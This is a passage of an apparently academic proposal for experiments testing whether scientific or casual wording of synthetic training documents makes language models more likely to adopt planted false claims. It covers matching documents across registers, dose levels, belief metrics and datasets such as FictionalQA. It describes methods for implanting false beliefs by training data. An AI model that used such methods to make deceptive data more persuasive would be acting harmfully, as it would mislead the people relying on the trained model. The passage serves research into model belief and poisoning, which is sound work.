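A casual post might state the fennel claim once in 300 words, while an abstract of the same length states it in the title, the results and the conclusion. A model trained on the abstract would see the claim three times as often. To prevent this, documents in every register should have the same average length, state the claim the same number of times and put it in similar places. Word order within the claim should match too, since it strongly affected learning in the experiments with random tags.

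Language models can rewrite thousands of documents, but their rewrites may not separate style from content. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote some pairs of headlines with the same content in different styles, and others with the same style but different content. A system was trained on these pairs to distinguish style from content, but the "style" it learned was mostly a headline's grammatical structure, which is much narrower than the researchers had intended.

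People should therefore check a sample of the rewrites. Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment could write down what each version claims, and others could compare their answers. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) lists four things that can change when someone rewords a finding: causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. For example, "may improve" in an abstract could easily become "gives you" in a forum post, which would make the claim stronger in the casual version.

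Sensationalism is harder to control because that list includes informal language as one of its signs, so a casual version could fail the check just for being casual. For this item, the readers should look for exaggeration and ignore slang.

Classifiers can detect differences that readers miss. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize the style of different Bible translations and varied how much content the styles shared. When the styles shared little content, the classifiers relied partly on what the verses were about, and they did worse once those clues were gone. Rotating every claim through every register should remove such clues. Researchers could confirm this by training a classifier to recognize register from some claims and testing it on others.

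Researchers could also delete the sentences that state the claim and train a second classifier to tell the true documents from the false ones. It should do no better than chance. If it does better, the false documents differ from the true ones in some other way.

### Choosing the doses and the claims

The doses should not be so low that no model believes the false claim, or so high that almost every model does. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per claim, so 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 would be reasonable doses for a similar model.

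Using several doses would also give a more concrete measure of the register effect. If 2,000 scientific reports produced the same belief rate as 3,000 casual posts, it would take 50 percent more casual posts than scientific reports to get the same effect. A single dose can't give this figure or show whether casual text would eventually reach the same belief rate.

Heavy training on false claims can also damage a model's ability to explain its answers. Churina and colleagues asked their models to justify the false answers they had learned. Early in training, the models gave fluent false explanations. After more than 1,000 steps, they often kept the false answer but justified it with repetitive loops or fragments. If one register caused this breakdown sooner than another, the gap could be mistaken for a difference in belief on tests that require long answers.

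The claims should range from plausible to absurd, and the researchers should measure the probability of each false answer before training. If all the claims were plausible, belief rates could be high in every register, and if all were absurd, they could be low in every register, so either set could obscure the effect of register. But splitting 100 claims into four equal groups would leave 25 in each, with a standard error of 0.06 per group. The experiment could then detect only large differences in how register affects plausible and implausible claims.

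### Testing the models

Researchers should write the test questions in all three registers, to show whether the models are only matching the style of the question. An average over the three registers is useful for the main result, but researchers should also report the results for each register separately.

Some models tend to answer "true" whatever the question. In their guessing game, Tian and Rizoiu corrected for this by asking about each group of four cities and then about the other four. The same method would work for a true and a false claim:

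$$b = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(q_F) - \ell(q_T)\big]\right)$$

Here $q_F$ is the question about the false claim, $q_T$ is the question about the true one, and $\ell$ is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A constant bias toward "true" raises both values of $\ell$ equally, so it cancels out. Each claim should have only one false version to keep the comparison fair.

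For claims about a number, an answer can also fall partway between the two versions. *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses an index that measures how far a model's estimate has moved from one value to another. For the baking claim, this would be

$$\frac{\text{answer} - 350}{450 - 350}$$

An answer of 420°F would score 0.7. This could detect a shift that a yes-or-no question would miss.

Researchers also need to count the questions that a model refuses to answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the original model declined about 50 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the trained one. They calculated belief rates only from the questions each model answered. If scientific documents made a model more willing to answer than casual posts did, leaving out refusals would mean comparing two different sets of questions.

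The people who score written answers shouldn't know how each model was trained. Tian and Rizoiu's two annotators didn't know, and they agreed on 656 of 660 answers about capitals. Hiding the training would be harder in an experiment on register, because a model trained on forum posts may write in that style and give away its training. Multiple-choice answers don't show writing style, so they are a useful check on the written ones.

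Finally, the tests should require the models to use the claim as well as recall it. Slocum and colleagues' models usually did both. However, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment models expressed when asked directly, but not their behavior in other tasks. Those documents may have changed an attitude more than a specific belief, which could explain the difference.

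Measuring how well a model predicts the training text can't replace these tests. When Khan, Khoury and Kosseim removed literature from the mixed training text, the model became much better at predicting unseen Québec French but lost nearly all of its gain on regional expressions. They think the remaining text was easier to predict.

### A version for cause and effect

A similar experiment could test whether scientific wording leads a model to mistake an association for a cause. Every document would report the same survey, in which adults who ate fennel seed daily had better night vision. Some documents would use scientific wording and others casual wording. Half of each group would add a causal claim that the survey doesn't support, such as "Fennel seed improves night vision."

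The test would ask what will happen if a person with poor night vision starts eating fennel seed and changes nothing else. The answer options should include "The survey can't tell us," which is the right answer. Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented events lacked this option.

Suppose that models predict an improvement at these rates:

| Register | Association only (%) | With causal sentence (%) |
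|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 35 | 70 |
| Casual | 33 | 55 |

In these invented results, models infer a cause from the association at nearly the same rate in both styles, 35 percent in the scientific style and 33 percent in the casual one. Adding the unsupported sentence raises the rate by 35 points in the scientific style but only 22 in the casual one. Scientific style would therefore be making an explicit causal claim more persuasive without making the association itself look much more causal.

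The documents without the extra sentence must contain no causal language, and it is easy to leave some in by mistake. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* counts "lead to" and "effective in" as causal, "may" as a sign of a weaker causal claim, and "associated with" as correlational. The automatic classifier in that study was trained on scientific text, so it might miss the causal meaning of an informal phrase like "fennel = night vision." Carro and colleagues classified headlines by hand, using similar categories, and people would probably need to classify the casual posts by hand too.

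Some models should also train on reports of a randomized trial in which fennel improved night vision. If these models don't predict an improvement, caution about the survey isn't evidence that a model can tell an association from a cause, because the model may be cautious about everything. Other models should train on a survey that found no association, to show how often a model predicts an improvement anyway.

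### Existing material

FictionalQA already has much of the structure this experiment needs. It has 15 documents about each of the 100 events: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also has 3,036 questions, after the researchers removed duplicates and any that GPT-4o could answer without the documents. They have since released another set of multiple-choice questions to fix some of the problems with the incorrect answer options.

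Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that they didn't explore the effect of style in any depth. They left out all the news articles in one experiment and all the blog posts in another, and models improved on the questions about as much as they did with all five styles. But GPT-4o wrote each document separately, so an encyclopedia entry and a blog post about the same event can contain different details. The dataset also has no scientific reports, and its invented events have no true versions to contradict.

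Researchers could adapt the dataset by inventing a second, conflicting set of facts for each event and writing both sets in every register. This would test how register affects learning about something new. To test whether register helps a false claim replace a true one, they could start from the full collection of 212 facts from which Churina and colleagues took their 52, although they would have to rewrite some academic passages to remove extra details.

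Writing new documents would be fairly cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 20 million tokens of synthetic documents, or $16 with a cheaper model. At those prices, 2,000 documents of 500 tokens for each of the 12 versions of 100 claims would cost between about $1,000 and $5,000. The higher doses would repeat the same documents. Training would be a larger job, because 12 versions at four doses with three seeds would take 144 runs. Leaving out news articles and source markers would reduce this to 48 runs, which would still be enough to measure the register effect.

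The table shows how far the main studies meet the requirements. For Slocum and colleagues, it covers the experiment in which they rewrote documents to change their credibility.

| Study | Same claims in each register | Matched truthful control | Several doses | Questions in several registers | Tests of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random facts, so no systematic difference | No | Only without conflicting facts | Yes | No |
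| Slocum and colleagues | Yes, but plain wording may change the claim | No | No | No | Yes |
| Churina and colleagues | Yes, but some details differ | Yes | Yes | No | Limited |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Registers not compared | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Same events, different details | No | Tracked during training | No | No |

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the register effect, and Tian and Rizoiu have the best controls for the effect of false text. Combining the two designs would provide most of the main experiment.

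### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for a preference for formal text make different predictions about the register effect:

| Explanation | Main experiment | After scientific text has been unreliable | With casual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn claims equally well from any register | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Scientific text is easier to learn from | Positive | Still positive | Still positive |
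| Models treat scientific style as a sign of truth | Positive | Smaller or negative | Still positive |
| Models repeat claims that match the question's register | Positive only with scientific questions | Same as before | Negative |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, if the register effect fell from 0.14 to 0.07 after the model was trained on unreliable scientific text, learned trust might account for about half of the effect and ease of learning for the rest.

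If instead the effect didn't fall, it could be because models don't use scientific style as a sign of truth, or because the first stage was too short to change a habit from pretraining. To tell these apart, researchers could add random tags to some first-stage documents and make the documents with one tag as unreliable as the scientific reports. If the model then learned new claims with that tag less well, but learned new claims in scientific reports as well as before, the first stage was long enough to teach it about an unreliable source. Ease of learning would then be the better explanation, although a familiar style might still be harder to discount than a new tag.
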